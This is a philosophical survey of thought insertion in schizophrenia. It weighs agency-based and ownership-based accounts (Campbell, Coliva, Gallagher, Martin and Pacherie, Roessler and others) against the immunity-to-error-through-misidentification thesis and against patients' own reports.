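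Bermúdez also argues that a full account of judgements about ownership has to give both their causes and people's reasons for making them, and that the comparator belongs only with the causes. Cells in my retina help to cause my judgement that there is a cat on the wall, but my reason for making it is that I can see the cat. Similarly, a comparator might explain why I can judge that I formed a thought without being my reason for the judgement. Bermúdez therefore thinks that Campbell leaves open why people normally take themselves to have authored their thoughts.

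Campbell could most naturally answer that the sense of active involvement supplies the reason and the comparator causes that sense. This would work for normal thinking, but patients would be judging from the absence of the feeling, which is weak evidence because so many ordinary thoughts arrive without effort. If they infer from the missing feeling that someone else must have produced the thought, they are relying on more than introspection, so their mistake doesn't count against the immunity thesis.

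### Does Campbell reject the immunity thesis?

Campbell's position is harder to state than his critics sometimes suggest. Champagne quotes the opening of the 1999 paper, where Campbell presents thought insertion as an apparent counterexample to the immunity thesis. Gallagher, in *Neurocognitive models of schizophrenia*, reads him as explaining how people can make errors of identification about their own thoughts. But in *The Ownership of Thoughts* (2002), Campbell starts by assuming that Shoemaker was right that self-ascriptions of present psychological states are "in general" immune. He thinks this immunity needs explaining, and he uses the two strands of ownership to show that a simple explanation fails.

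Campbell had himself proposed the simple explanation of this immunity, which he calls the Introspectionist explanation. On this explanation, all that makes a thought mine is that I can ascribe it to myself by introspection, so I can't introspect a thought, ascribe it to myself and be wrong about whose it is. He had preferred this to the view that immunity follows from the meaning of "I", on which "I" simply stands for whoever owns these particular mental states. By 2002 he thought the Introspectionist explanation was too simple, because it leaves out authorship. It shows at most that I can't be wrong about being aware of a thought.

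Shoemaker distinguished two strengths of immunity, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection *Immunity to Error Through Misidentification: New Essays* explains in discussing Coliva's contribution. A judgement is immune *de facto* if only circumstances that could have been different protect it from misidentification. It is *logically* immune if misidentification is impossible in any circumstances. "I was in Scotland five years ago", when I judge it from memory, is a good candidate for de facto immunity. I can't normally have anyone else's memories, but if a surgeon had somehow copied another person's memories into my brain, I could be wrong about who was in Scotland.

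Campbell's account implies that judgements about authorship are immune only de facto, for as long as the mechanism works. Judgements about awareness remain logically immune, since a thought that I am introspecting is a thought that I am aware of. The thesis says that errors through misidentification *cannot* occur, so it is false if they can occur when a mechanism breaks. But Campbell's account makes the thesis false only if "I am thinking that it is raining" includes the claim that I formed the thought. Gallagher's defence depends on the same ambiguity.

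Gallagher and Campbell therefore agree on much more than they seem to. They disagree about whether producing a thought is part of what we ordinarily mean by calling it ours, and psychiatric findings cannot settle that question.

### Coliva's defence

Coliva (2002), in *Thought insertion and immunity to error through misidentification*, defends the logical version of the thesis. She holds that there is no possible world in which someone ascribes a mental state to herself from introspective awareness of it and is wrong about whether she is the one who has it. Palmira points out that she and Campbell are both concerned with de re misidentification, the kind in Shoemaker's original definition, which rests on a false identity belief such as "that person is me". Her defence can be set out in four steps:

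1. A de re misidentification requires a false identity belief among the grounds of the judgement.
2. When I judge by introspection that I am thinking *T*, my grounds include no identity belief.
3. Being introspectively aware of *T* is enough to make me its thinker.
4. So I can't introspect *T*, ascribe it to myself and be wrong about who is thinking it.

The second step is as plausible for thoughts as it is for pains. But an identity belief can matter to a judgement without being part of the reasoning behind it, and Coliva took account of this in later work, which Palmira summarises. If I judge that Alice is reading *Infinite Jest*, my grounds may include the belief that the person I can see is Alice, and I would mention that belief if someone asked how I knew. When I remember being in Scotland, by contrast, I would never mention the belief that I am the person whose past the memory comes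 from. Coliva classes this belief as a *background presupposition*, something I take for granted when I make the judgement but do not base it on.

Campbell could use this distinction against her. On his account, someone who says "this is my thought" takes for granted that the person who is aware of the thought is the person who formed it. Nobody infers anything from this assumption, so it isn't among the grounds for the judgement. But if the assumption could be false, ordinary judgements about our own thoughts would resemble the memory of Scotland, safe from error in normal circumstances but not in strange ones. Coliva's third step excludes this. If being aware of a thought is enough to make me its thinker, there aren't two roles that different people could fill, so there is no identity to presuppose.

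Coliva therefore needs to describe the delusion differently from Campbell, who thinks the patient has reached a false but reasonable answer to the question of who formed the thought. She treats the report as the expression of a *cognitive illusion*. The patient seems to be aware of a thought that belongs to someone else, but on her view this is impossible, because being aware of the thought would make it the patient's own. Similarly, someone who looks at a drawing of an impossible staircase and seems to see steps that climb for ever has not mistaken one real staircase for another.

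Hoerl gives this description some support, although he is not defending Coliva. Patients with a certain kind of memory loss make up stories about events that never happened. We can understand how things seem to them because they draw on real experiences, put in the wrong context, and because we know what it would be for such events to have happened. But Hoerl doubts that we know what it would be for another person's thought to be in one's mind. If we don't, it is misleading to say that the patient has merely chosen the wrong thinker, since that suggests we understand what it would be for the patient to be right.

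### Signatures and shared bodies

In his reply, Campbell tries to make authorship more intuitive by comparing a thought to a signature. Asking whose signature is on a document means asking who made the marks. Even a forger's perfect copy isn't my signature, because I have to write it myself. Similarly, other people can influence what I think, or supply every idea I have, but I still play a part that nobody else does in forming each particular thought. Campbell adds the example of dictation, in which you decide every word in my notes but I write the sentences. On this view, Mellor's patient is complaining that Andrews formed the very token thought that is now in the patient's mind, not that Andrews had the idea first.

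Coliva (2002), in *On What There Really Is to Our Notion of Ownership*, replies that if awareness and authorship are independent, it must be possible for someone to be introspectively aware of a thought that another person formed. Her example is multiple personality, taken literally, in which two people, *A* and *B*, inhabit one body and *A* has access to *B*'s thoughts. *A* could then truly say, "I am aware of this thought, but *B* produced it." On Campbell's account, patients with thought insertion make a claim of the same sort that happens to be false.

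Coliva thinks that this gets the disorder wrong. She asks why we regard what patients say as a symptom of mental illness if it is reasonable and could even be true, and why we should try to cure them "rather than just, at most, correct" them. I think this objection proves little. A man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning his water believes something that could be true, and psychiatrists may still have to treat him. For a belief like this to be a delusion, it may be enough that the patient holds on to it whatever anyone says, and Campbell can also point to a faulty mechanism. Bermúdez makes the opposite complaint, that treating the reports as incoherent trivialises the illness, so the seriousness of the illness doesn't support either view.

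The disagreement about possibility matters more, and Coliva says that the whole dispute depends on it. She holds that awareness and authorship cannot be separated, and that Campbell's only support for separating them is the signature analogy. She begins her criticism by imagining a woman, NN, who looks at a piece of paper with "NN" written on it. Anyone can look at the marks on the paper, so NN can examine them before she knows who wrote them. A thought, by contrast, is available to introspection only when somebody is having it, and the person who can introspect it seems to be the person who is having it. The analogy explains what Campbell means by authorship, but it doesn't show that we could be aware of a thought that we had not formed.

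A different example better supports Campbell's separation of awareness from authorship. Suppose a surgeon stimulates part of my brain and the words "the grass looks cool" run through my mind, with my beliefs and interests playing no part. I am aware of the thought, but by Campbell's standard I didn't form it. So I can apparently be aware of a thought without being its author, unless Coliva counts having a thought as forming it. But it would still be natural to say that *I* had the thought and that the surgeon caused me to have it. Few people would call it the surgeon's thought. The example therefore also casts doubt on Campbell's claim that authorship is part of ownership.

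It isn't clear that Campbell needed the separation of awareness from authorship to explain the patients. On his own account, real patients both form *T* and are aware of it, but fail to recognise that they formed it. To explain that failure, he needs only a gap in what the patient knows. People can be mistaken about things that could not have been otherwise, as when someone who has seen Venus in the morning and in the evening doubts that it is one planet.

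Coliva's third step doesn't close this gap. If awareness of *T* is enough to make me its thinker, I can't be wrong when I claim *T* as mine. But patients deny that *T* is theirs, and the step implies only that this denial is false. Palmira notes that Frédérique de Vignemont and Langland-Hassan have tried to save the immunity thesis by saying that patients make only mistakes of denial, while the thesis concerns mistakes of attribution. Palmira disagrees, because someone can be wrong about which thing has a property by denying that property of the thing that has it. Coliva's first step protects her view from this objection insofar as a bare denial needs no false identity belief. But the step doesn't rule out which-object misidentification, which doesn't require such a belief.

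### The Andrews report, line by line

The accounts differ on how to interpret almost everything Mellor's patient says. The table follows the order of the patient's report. As before, *T* is one of the thoughts that the patient attributes to Andrews.

| The patient's report | Campbell | Coliva |
|---|---|---|
| I think the garden looks nice. | The patient is aware of this thought, formed it and recognises both facts. | The patient is aware of this thought, so it is the patient's. |
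| Andrews's thoughts come into my mind. | The patient is right to be aware of *T* in their own mind but wrong that Andrews formed it. | The patient is aware of *T*, so it can't be Andrews's. |
| There are no other thoughts there, only his. | "There" concerns awareness and "his" concerns authorship, so the sentence is consistent but false. | No thought could be there, in the patient's awareness, and belong only to him. |
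| He flashes his thoughts on to my mind as on to a screen. | This is an intelligible picture of one person forming a thought that another is aware of. | This is an illusion, since a screen doesn't think the pictures on it, while the patient does think *T*. |

The first line is undisputed, and the disagreement begins with the second. In Palmira's restatement of Campbell's version of the complaint, the patient says "I am recipient-thinking" the thought, but Andrews is "author-thinking" it. These awkward verbs serve to make the complaint consistent. They also show that several steps separate the patient's experience from the report. The patient is aware of *T*, has no sense of having formed it, judges that they did not form it, and then judges that Andrews did.

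Campbell has a counterexample only if introspection supports the judgement "I did not form *T*" without help from other beliefs. He also has to show that forming a thought is part of what makes it mine. Otherwise, Gallagher can accept every step of Campbell's argument and still deny that the patient has misidentified the thinker. Neither claim explains why the patient names Andrews. The broken mechanism might make a thought seem to have no author, but it could hardly supply the name of a television presenter. The only belief in the patient's report that could be a false identity belief is "the person who formed *T* is Andrews", and the patient can hardly have got that from introspection.

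The man in Allison-Bolger's material who concluded "I don't think that was mine" makes a better test because he names nobody, so the only question is whether he is wrong about being the thinker. Campbell can say that he is, because the man denies forming a thought that he did form. Coliva can agree that the denial is false and still say that he has made no de re misidentification, since he hasn't confused one person with another. But Shoemaker's definition doesn't cover every way of being wrong about who has a property, so her defence doesn't succeed against Campbell. It shows at most that patients don't make the kind of error Shoemaker defined.

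Coliva's stronger claim, that awareness and authorship of a thought always go together, must also hold for the shared body. If *A* really introspects a thought that *B* formed, the claim is false. Coliva could reply that *A* learns of the thought in some way other than introspection, as one might overhear a remark. But *A*'s access could be so direct that the only reason to describe it this way would be the assumption that people introspect only their own thoughts, which is what the case was supposed to test. She could also deny that *A* and *B* are different people, in which case the thought belongs to that one person. This seems the better reply, although it makes her view depend on how we count people in a single body.

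### What the patient does with a thought

Campbell and Coliva both explain ownership of a thought by how it arises or how its thinker knows about it. Hoerl suggests that ownership also depends on what the thinker does with the thought next. When I imagine what my sister thinks about the roses, I don't use the result to decide what *I* should believe about them, but when I reach my own conclusion, it changes what I believe and may affect what I do. On Hoerl's view, a thought belongs to me partly because I use it in a way that helps to shape my later beliefs, desires and interests.

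He develops the suggestion from a remark by Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I believe there will be a war, I consider whether there will be a war rather than search my mind for a belief, and my answer also tells me what I believe. Richard Moran added that this makes sense only if I am making up my mind. If I treat "what do I believe?" as a purely theoretical question about a person who happens to be me, I can't answer it by thinking about the war.

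Hoerl proposes that some patients have stopped making up their minds in this sense. He takes the idea from Jonathan Lang, a patient who described schizophrenia as a withdrawal from activity in which his concerns moved into an "ideological domain". Such a person could still have thoughts, and even find questions answered, but the answers would no longer be their own conclusions. It might then make little sense to them to say that the thoughts belonged to their own history in particular. Campbell's patient still tries to think actively and has lost only the signal that this is happening, whereas Hoerl's has withdrawn from active thinking.

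If Hoerl is right, Campbell's separation of awareness from authorship is harder to maintain than it seems. Someone who no longer takes part in settling what to believe may also lose their grasp of the idea that a thought is part of their own mental life. They would then be uncertain about the boundary between themselves and the world, which Sigmund Freud thought could happen in mental illness and which Stephens and Graham tried to avoid attributing to patients. Coliva could welcome the connection between the two strands, but not the possibility that a patient might lose both while remaining conscious of the thought.

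Hoerl calls the proposal very speculative, and it does not easily explain why the symptom is so selective. A general withdrawal from making up one's mind should affect most of a person's thinking, but Mellor's patient disowns some thoughts, attributing them to Eamonn Andrews, and has no trouble saying "I think the garden looks nice".

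## The view that ownership itself is lost

Gallagher and Campbell both hold that patients still own inserted thoughts in one sense, because the thoughts occur in their minds. Other philosophers reply that this isn't enough for ownership, just as a laptop in my house may belong to someone else. Langland-Hassan notes that thoughts seem different, since we naturally assume that any thought in our own mind must be ours. But patients say that the thoughts are in their minds and belong to someone else, and the philosophers who deny ownership accept what they say.

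On this view, patients don't experience or acknowledge the inserted thought as their own, even though it occurs in their minds. They lack what I will call *full ownership* of it. Accounts differ on what full ownership requires, and an example helps to test them. A man is interviewing people for a job. One applicant has a strong foreign accent, and he finds himself thinking that she must be slow. He rejects the thought at once and is ashamed of it. His shame shows that he counts the thought as his. If he believed a stranger had put it there, he would more likely be frightened or angry. An account that implies his thought should seem inserted must be wrong about what patients lack.

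### Reasons and commitment

Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome argued in 2009 that patients typically neither own nor author their inserted thoughts. On this view, owning a thought requires both having direct access to it and acknowledging it as one's own, and authoring it requires being able to give reasons for it. Authorship in Campbell's sense depends instead on how the thought arose. If I picked up an opinion from my parents without thinking about it, I can still be its author in Bortolotti and Broome's sense if I can defend it now.

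The interviewer can't defend his thought but does acknowledge it, so on this account he owns it without being its author. That is the right result, but it follows only because the account includes acknowledgement in ownership. A patient's refusal to acknowledge the thought is the symptom that needs explaining, and a lack of reasons doesn't explain it. The interviewer has no reasons for his thought and still counts it as his, while the man in Allison-Bolger's material disowned a thought he found logical.

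Parrott (2015), in *Explaining Inserted Thoughts*, examines a broader requirement that Patrizia Pedrini has proposed. If someone asks why I am thinking about the beach, I may answer that I am tired, which gives a cause of the thought but doesn't justify it. Pedrini suggests that a thought seems mine if I am disposed either to give its cause or to justify it. This accommodates the interviewer, who might blame his thought on the jokes he heard as a boy. But Parrott has daydreams that he isn't disposed to explain at all, and they don't seem alien to him.

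Patients also readily give causes for their inserted thoughts. Parrott quotes one who said a thought "was given to me electrically" and another who said "the houses had put them in my head". These are bad explanations, but people with delusions can explain thoughts they do own just as badly. One man who thought he was a robot explained this by saying he was the subject of an experiment to make him less predictable. So a bizarre explanation can't be what makes a thought seem inserted.

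Fernández (2010), in *Thought insertion and self-knowledge*, proposes that patients don't experience being committed to some of their own beliefs. He explains this with a theory of how people normally know what they believe. If someone asks whether I believe the shop is shut, I think of its dark windows. They are my evidence that it is shut, and from the same evidence I conclude that I believe it is shut. When I learn of a belief this way, I feel some pressure to agree with it. Someone who became aware of a belief in another way might feel no such pressure, and the belief could then seem to be somebody else's.

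This account predicts that inserted thoughts are beliefs to which the patient feels no commitment. If the interviewer doesn't believe that the applicant is slow, the account makes no prediction about him. But he may have a prejudice that still affects the marks he gives. In that case he has a belief that he isn't committed to, and the account wrongly predicts that it will seem inserted.

Fernández's account is also too narrow, because a lack of commitment may explain some inserted beliefs but can't explain the symptom in general. "Kill God" is a command, so it can't be true or false, and the man who disowned the thought of buying bananas wasn't disowning a belief about them. Parrott agrees with Pedrini that patients disown thoughts they merely entertain, which nobody could endorse or reject with reasons.

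Sousa and Swiney criticised Fernández's account and defended a version of Gallagher's. They think patients who call a thought someone else's mean that someone else produced it, though these patients may also imply that they disagree with it. Frith's patient said "it's just like my mind working, but it isn't", and Sousa and Swiney take "my mind" to mean whatever produces his thoughts. According to Seeger's (2013) *Commentary on Martin & Pacherie. Out of nowhere*, they divide the sense of agency into *intentional agency*, the sense of deliberately guiding a thought, and *causal agency*, the sense of generating it, whether or not one meant to.

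The interviewer has no sense of intentional agency over his thought, but he does have a sense of causal agency. Sousa and Swiney hold that patients lack even the sense of causal agency. Their view also answers the objection about the tune in the head, which a person generates without meaning to. But it requires stray thoughts to come with some experience of having generated them, and few people would report noticing such an experience.

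### Thoughts that come from nowhere

Martin and Pacherie (2013), in *Out of nowhere*, give the most detailed account of how patients might lose full ownership. They begin by rejecting a two-step argument that patients must retain it. The first step is that anyone who is aware of a thought by introspection experiences it as occurring in their own mind. The second is that anyone who experiences a thought this way also experiences it as theirs. Martin and Pacherie reply that the second step assumes what it is supposed to prove, and that patients' reports are evidence against it.

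They also cite thought broadcast, in which thoughts seem to leave patients' heads but patients still regard them as their own. If a thought can seem mine without seeming to be in my mind, the two experiences are distinct. This example is less convincing than the argument from patients' reports, because a thought has to be in my head before it can leave, so these patients may well have experienced it as occurring in their minds. The argument from reports, however, depends on taking "not mine" as a description of the experience rather than a conclusion drawn from it.

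Martin and Pacherie's own account starts from the causes of ordinary thoughts. Someone who sees a bird outside the window may think "yet another pigeon!" The sight of the bird prompts the thought, but so do the person's beliefs, mood and memories. Someone who believes that Toronto has no pigeons, only turtledoves, will think on seeing the same bird there that it is a turtledove. They propose that the brain normally links each thought to its causes, and that full ownership depends on this link:

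1. Something prompts a thought, such as a sight, a memory or an earlier thought.
2. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information for a short time, keeps the thought connected to what prompted it.
3. The thought then feels normal and seems to be the person's own, even if they can't say what prompted it.
4. If the connection fails, the thought seems to come out of nowhere, and the person has no sense that it is theirs.
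5. Because the thought is in their mind but doesn't seem to be theirs, they don't feel that they produced it either.
6. They look for an explanation and may attribute the thought to a person, a machine or God.

On this account, the sense of agency disappears because full ownership does. Martin and Pacherie distinguish thoughts that come out of nowhere from thoughts that come out of the blue. Suppose a man exercising at the gym suddenly thinks that he mustn't forget his laptop for that evening's meeting. The thought surprises him because it has nothing to do with exercise, but it still seems to be his, because his brain has linked it to his memory of the meeting or to a glimpse of the laptop. It comes out of the blue. An inserted thought comes out of nowhere because it has no such link, whether or not its content is surprising.

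The account correctly predicts that the interviewer will regard his thought as his own, because the applicant's accent prompted it and that link doesn't depend on whether he agrees with the thought or can defend it. The account also fits Mellor's patient, who looks at the garden and regards the thought that it looks nice as their own. Martin and Pacherie expect the link to survive more often when the prompt is conspicuous, because patients in memory experiments do better when the relevant information stands out. If they are right, thoughts with an obvious prompt should seldom seem inserted, which could be tested.

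Their evidence comes mostly from studies of how people with schizophrenia combine information. In an experiment by Place and Gilmore (1980), patients and healthy participants counted two to six lines flashed on a screen. When the lines all ran in the same direction, so that most people would see them as a group, the patients did worse than the healthy participants. When horizontal and vertical lines were mixed, the patients did better. General confusion or poor effort can't easily explain this advantage. It suggests that the patients grouped the lines less, which helped when grouping made counting harder.

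Patients also have impaired working memory and make less use of context in understanding words. But none of this shows that the same problem affects their sense that a thought is theirs. These studies found impairments in schizophrenia generally, but only a minority of patients have thought insertion. If weak links between thoughts and their causes produce the symptom, something else has to explain why the other patients don't have it. Martin and Pacherie suggest that working memory fails only some of the time. This could explain why a patient disowns only some thoughts, but it doesn't explain why most patients never disown any.

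They also have trouble explaining why a thought from nowhere should seem *not mine* rather than merely odd. If I can't explain why a thought has occurred to me, I normally call it a strange thought of mine. Martin and Pacherie reply that my brain has linked the thought to its cause even when I can't name that cause, as it can when a picture flashed too briefly to notice affects a person's response. This is possible, but nobody can check it by asking people what their thoughts are like, since I may never notice the link that is supposed to make a thought seem mine.

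### Following one's own thinking

Johannes Roessler thinks it is a mistake to look within a single thought for what is missing in thought insertion. According to *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* (Wilkinson and Alderson-Day, 2015), he starts from two accounts of self-knowledge that he finds in Gilbert Ryle. In one, people are "alive to" their thinking as they do it, much as someone giving directions knows what they have said and where they are going with it. In the other, they eavesdrop on their inner speech and interpret it as they would another person's words. Roessler holds that we nearly always know our thoughts in the first way, but that in thought insertion this awareness breaks down and the patient can't make sense of a thought as part of an ongoing process of thinking.

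The interviewer can follow how he heard the accent, had the thought, rejected it and felt ashamed. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day suggest that a view like Roessler's can treat obsessive thoughts similarly, because people can be alive to a thought without having chosen it or agreeing with it. The account also fits the man with the bananas, who complained that the thought interrupted what he was thinking about. But the man at the gym doesn't disown the thought about the laptop, though it interrupts him too. Roessler could say that this man is alive to the interruption as well. But unless we can tell in some other way when a person is alive to a thought, this only restates that the thought seems to be his.

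Rachel Gunn reaches a similar view from patients' accounts. She argues that inserted thoughts lack "personal ownership", the sense that a thought fits one's experience and circumstances. This differs from the fit with one's self-image that Stephens and Graham require, since the interviewer's thought may fit his experience but conflict badly with who he thinks he is.

Roessler's approach describes what patients have lost better than it explains how they lost it. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day mention overwhelming emotion and poor working memory as possible causes, and poor working memory would bring the view close to Martin and Pacherie's. In *Thought insertion and the ontology of thinking*, Roessler questions whether understanding the delusion requires making sense of it. If it doesn't, an account of thought insertion need not follow Campbell's in turning the patient's claim into something a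 reasonable person might say.

### Disowned thoughts and disowned bodies

In *Thought insertion as a disownership symptom*, Maiese (2015) supports the ownership view by comparing thought insertion with other symptoms of schizophrenia. Some patients feel alienated from their bodies, and others experience "unworlding", in which they lose their hold on their surroundings. Maiese argues that the same disturbance underlies all these symptoms. Like Martin and Pacherie, she thinks that ownership depends on linking an experience to its causes and context, but in her view the whole living body makes this link, guided by *affective framing*, the way a person's feelings pick out what matters to them. When affective framing weakens, patients lose their grip on both bodily sensations and thoughts.

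Maiese can explain why the interviewer still owns his thought, because his shame shows that it matters to him. Her account seems to predict that emotionally flat thoughts are the most likely to seem inserted. The thought about bananas fits this prediction, but "Kill God" doesn't, and Gallagher observed that inserted thoughts often concern emotionally charged people and themes. Maiese could reply that the loss of ownership comes first, and that a patient may then respond strongly to the thought because it seems alien.

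The comparison with the body makes it more plausible that people with schizophrenia can lose ownership in general, but it doesn't show that they lose it for inserted thoughts. Frith's patient with a delusion of control still spoke of "my fingers", so people with schizophrenia can also lose agency without losing ownership. Like Hoerl's proposal, a general loss of grip leaves unclear why patients disown only some of their thoughts. Maiese suggests that body-centred treatments might help restore ownership. If they reduced thought insertion, that would give her view some support, though they might work for other reasons.

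### Gallagher's reply

Gallagher (2015), in *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion*, replies that his critics use a more demanding concept of ownership, and that ownership in this sense ultimately depends on the sense of agency. The original problem would therefore still be a loss of agency, even if patients lose full ownership as a result.

This works well against the accounts based on reasons and commitment. Defending a thought and committing oneself to its truth are naturally understood as things a person does, so if patients lose ownership because they can no longer do them, Gallagher can say that they have lost agency first. It works less well against Martin and Pacherie, because the brain links a thought about a pigeon to the sight of a pigeon without any decision or effort by the person. A person can have full ownership of the tune in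 their head without any sense of deliberately producing it, so full ownership can't depend on that kind of agency.

Martin and Pacherie also cite evidence that the sense of agency depends on the sense of ownership. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012) found that healthy people felt more control over a movement when the moving body part seemed to be theirs, but that controlling the movement didn't make the body part seem more their own. The study was about bodies, and thoughts may be different. Some patients feel that they control other people's thoughts, which suggests that people can have a sense of agency over thoughts they don't regard as theirs.

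Gallagher has since described agency more broadly. In *Agency and Anxiety*, Gallagher and Trigg (2016) argue that the sense of agency draws on prior plans, control of movement, awareness of what one's actions achieve, and later judgements about those actions. Someone who buys a red Mustang on impulse may feel less in control than someone who planned the purchase, and even less so after remembering a resolution to use less fuel. They add that social and institutional circumstances can also strengthen or weaken the sense of agency.

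If agency includes this much, full ownership may well depend on some part of it. But then saying that patients have lost agency is less informative, because the claim no longer specifies what has gone wrong. *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* (2023) raises a related dilemma for those who explain thought insertion by a loss of agency. They either attribute an implausibly strong kind of agency to normal thinkers or appeal to agency in a way that adds nothing to the explanation. Sousa and Swiney's notion of causal agency avoids the first problem but is open to the second, unless having a sense of generating a thought amounts to more than the thought's not seeming alien.

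### How much of the dispute is about words

Seeger argues that Martin and Pacherie's dispute with their opponents is largely verbal. When Gallagher says that patients retain a sense of ownership, he means that they experience the thought as occurring in them, and Martin and Pacherie agree. When Martin and Pacherie say that patients lose it, they mean that the thought feels disconnected and seems to come from nowhere, and Gallagher needn't deny this. Seeger is right about the word "ownership", because Martin and Pacherie's definition, a feeling "that our thoughts belong to us", could cover either claim.

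Seeger goes further and says that Martin and Pacherie's view closely resembles Sousa and Swiney's, because in both the patient doesn't experience having caused the thought. But the views differ, because knowing where a thought came from isn't the same as feeling that I caused it. *Authorship and control over thoughts* (2015) discusses "communicated thoughts", which a person has because they understood what someone else said. If a friend tells me that the shop is shut, I don't claim to be the author of that thought, but I know where it came from. Martin and Pacherie can therefore say that I own it because my brain has linked it to my friend's words. Sousa and Swiney have to say that I also feel that I generated it, perhaps in understanding what my friend said.

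Philosophers also disagree about whether anything is missing from the patient's experience at all. Parrott, in *Subjective Misidentification and Thought Insertion*, argues that patients have ordinary awareness of the thought but also a sense that this awareness is highly unusual. He could accept that patients call the thought someone else's but reject every account on which they have lost a feeling of ownership or agency. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson (2015), in *Thought Insertion Clarified*, find the distinction between agency and ownership unhelpful. They hold that the content of the thought seems alien, rather than the episode of thinking, and that patients experience this content almost as if they were perceiving it. Stipulating what "ownership" means won't resolve these disagreements, because they are about what the experience is like.

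### Consequences for the immunity thesis

If Bortolotti and Broome are right, a patient can have direct access to a thought without ascribing it to themselves. This is compatible with the immunity thesis, which doesn't require people to ascribe a thought to themselves whenever they could. A patient who concludes that a thought is Andrews's because they can't give reasons for it is relying on more than introspection. The same is true on Pedrini's account.

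On Fernández's theory, I can know that I believe the shop is shut on the basis of my evidence that it is. My judgement then doesn't rest on awareness of the belief, so it isn't introspection-based in the sense the immunity thesis requires, and the thesis doesn't apply to it. The judgement may still be safe from misidentification, since I never have to identify the believer. On Sousa and Swiney's account, patients are wrong about who generated a thought, so Gallagher's defence applies equally to their account and his own.

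Martin and Pacherie's view challenges the thesis more strongly, as does Maiese's. If I judge a thought to be mine because it *feels* like mine, and that feeling depends on a mechanism that can fail, my judgement may be immune only de facto, as judgements about authorship are on Campbell's account. But when the mechanism fails, the likely mistake is to deny that a thought is mine when it is, which may not count as misidentification. Martin and Pacherie also think the patient moves from "not mine" to "Andrews's" in trying to explain the experience, so the patient doesn't attribute the thought to Andrews by introspection alone.

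Roessler's view is the most favourable to the immunity thesis in normal circumstances. Someone who is aware of their own thinking doesn't first notice a thought and then work out who is having it. A patient who has lost this awareness might have to eavesdrop on the thought instead, and so could be wrong about whose it is. Defenders of the thesis could reply that eavesdropping isn't introspection. But the patient is listening to their own inner speech, which nobody else can hear, so it is hard to see what else to call it but introspection.

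## What patients' reports and laboratory imitations can show

Most of what Mellor's patient says is compatible with both Gallagher's view and Martin and Pacherie's, so more quotations of the same kind won't settle their dispute. It might be settled if patients' reports, taken together, consistently pointed to one missing experience, or if an experimenter produced the symptom in a healthy person by removing the sense of agency or the sense of ownership. The evidence so far doesn't establish either.

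### How clinicians sort the reports

Mellor (1970), in *First Rank Symptoms of Schizophrenia*, assessed patients with schizophrenia when they were admitted to hospital, on the assumption that the symptoms that define an illness should be most prominent in its acute phase. Of these patients, 19.7% had thought insertion, but this figure may not hold for patients living at home.

*Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion* credits Mellor with defining inserted thoughts as thoughts that lack the familiar feeling of being one's own and that enter the mind without one's volition. Ownership theorists emphasise the first condition and agency theorists the second, so either side can cite a patient who fits the definition.

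Clinicians also use what patients say about ownership to decide which symptom a patient has. One man told psychiatrists that "great forces" were working against his thinking but that his thoughts were still his own, which counts as influenced thinking. Clinicians classify a symptom as thought insertion only if the patient disowns the thoughts, so it is not a discovery that people with thought insertion do this.

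Reported rates differ greatly depending on whether researchers count influenced thinking or thought insertion. Peralta and Cuesta found influenced thinking in 35.8% of patients with schizophrenia, nearly twice the rate of thought insertion. In mood disorders the figures were 27.7% and 7.2%, a ratio of almost four to one. The difference between these ratios gives some reason to think that the two terms are more than different words for the same experience. If patients had one experience and chose between two descriptions of it at random, the ratio should be much the same in every illness. But people with schizophrenia might also describe the same experience more strangely than people with depression do.

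### Hesitant patients and certain ones

Allison-Bolger's 1999 collection of statements preserves more of what patients say before anyone sorts it. The man who wondered "if that's me" described a light feeling "as though I'm actually thinking it", then corrected himself with "or you're receiving it rather". As Hoerl quotes him, he also called the thought "inspirational" and compared it to a piece of information. The correction sounds like a report of lost agency, because he replaces thinking the thought with receiving it. But he later concluded that the thought wasn't his, which sounds like lost ownership.

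The woman in the same collection gives ownership theorists their best evidence. She said that a thought sometimes seemed to be her own, "but I don't get the feeling that it is", and that "the feeling is that it is somebody else's". But she spoke of thoughts "being put into me" when the interviewer asked about other people's thoughts, and the question may have given her the idea of insertion. She also called the thoughts "very similar to what I would be like normally", which no theory based on their content would predict.

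Other patients are much more definite. One could identify the exact point at which a thought entered his head. Another blamed the television and radio for thoughts that someone had "tampered with electrically", and said these always felt the same way, recognisably different from his own. A patient in Jaspers's textbook received thoughts "like a gift" and did not dare to pass them on as the patient's own. That reluctance is about who deserves credit for a thought, so it fits Campbell's notion of authorship better than it fits the idea of a missing feeling.

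Some people who give such reports don't seem ill. Jackson and Fulford (1997) described a man they called Simon, a successful professional who said that household appliances affected his thinking. He said that the things that came to him were not what he had been thinking about, and that they "short circuit the brain, and bring their message". Like the man with the bananas, he complained of an interruption, but he said where the message came from without making clear whose thought it was.

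It is hard to find one feeling that all these people have lost. The reports may come from different experiences that clinicians group together because the patients use similar words. In that case, Gallagher could be right about some patients and Martin and Pacherie about others.

Clayton and Grover (2026), in *Dream Insertion*, describe a 34-year-old man with schizophrenia, for whom several drugs had failed, who believed that an outside agent could enter his sleep and insert dreams. Most people have no sense of producing their dreams, yet they don't attribute them to anyone else. A missing sense of agency therefore can't explain why his dreams seemed to come from outside. This is the same objection as the one about the tune in the head. But the case gives only limited support to the ownership view, because he could believe that someone had put a dream into his mind and still regard it as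 his dream.

### Voices that make no sound

Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the term "schizophrenia", recorded patients with "soundless voices" and others with "audible thoughts". Wilkinson and Alderson-Day describe three possible interpretations of this overlap. Inserted thoughts and voices could be the same experience described in two ways, as Langland-Hassan suspects. They could be variants of one experience, some more like hearing than others. Or they could be separate symptoms that often occur together, in which case they may need separate explanations.

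Parnas (2023), in *Are auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia just "voices" or something different?*, interviewed patients with paranoid schizophrenia who heard voices and had returned to hospital. Parnas notes that other changes, including interference with thinking and hearing one's thoughts aloud, precede and accompany the voices and are difficult to distinguish from them. Humpston, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *From Computation to the First-Person*, argue that hearing voices and interference with thinking may sometimes be inseparable. They quote a 2009 online post whose writer supposes that everyone hears a voice that is their thoughts, and says that it becomes a voice in your head only when such voices "start having their own mind and willpower".

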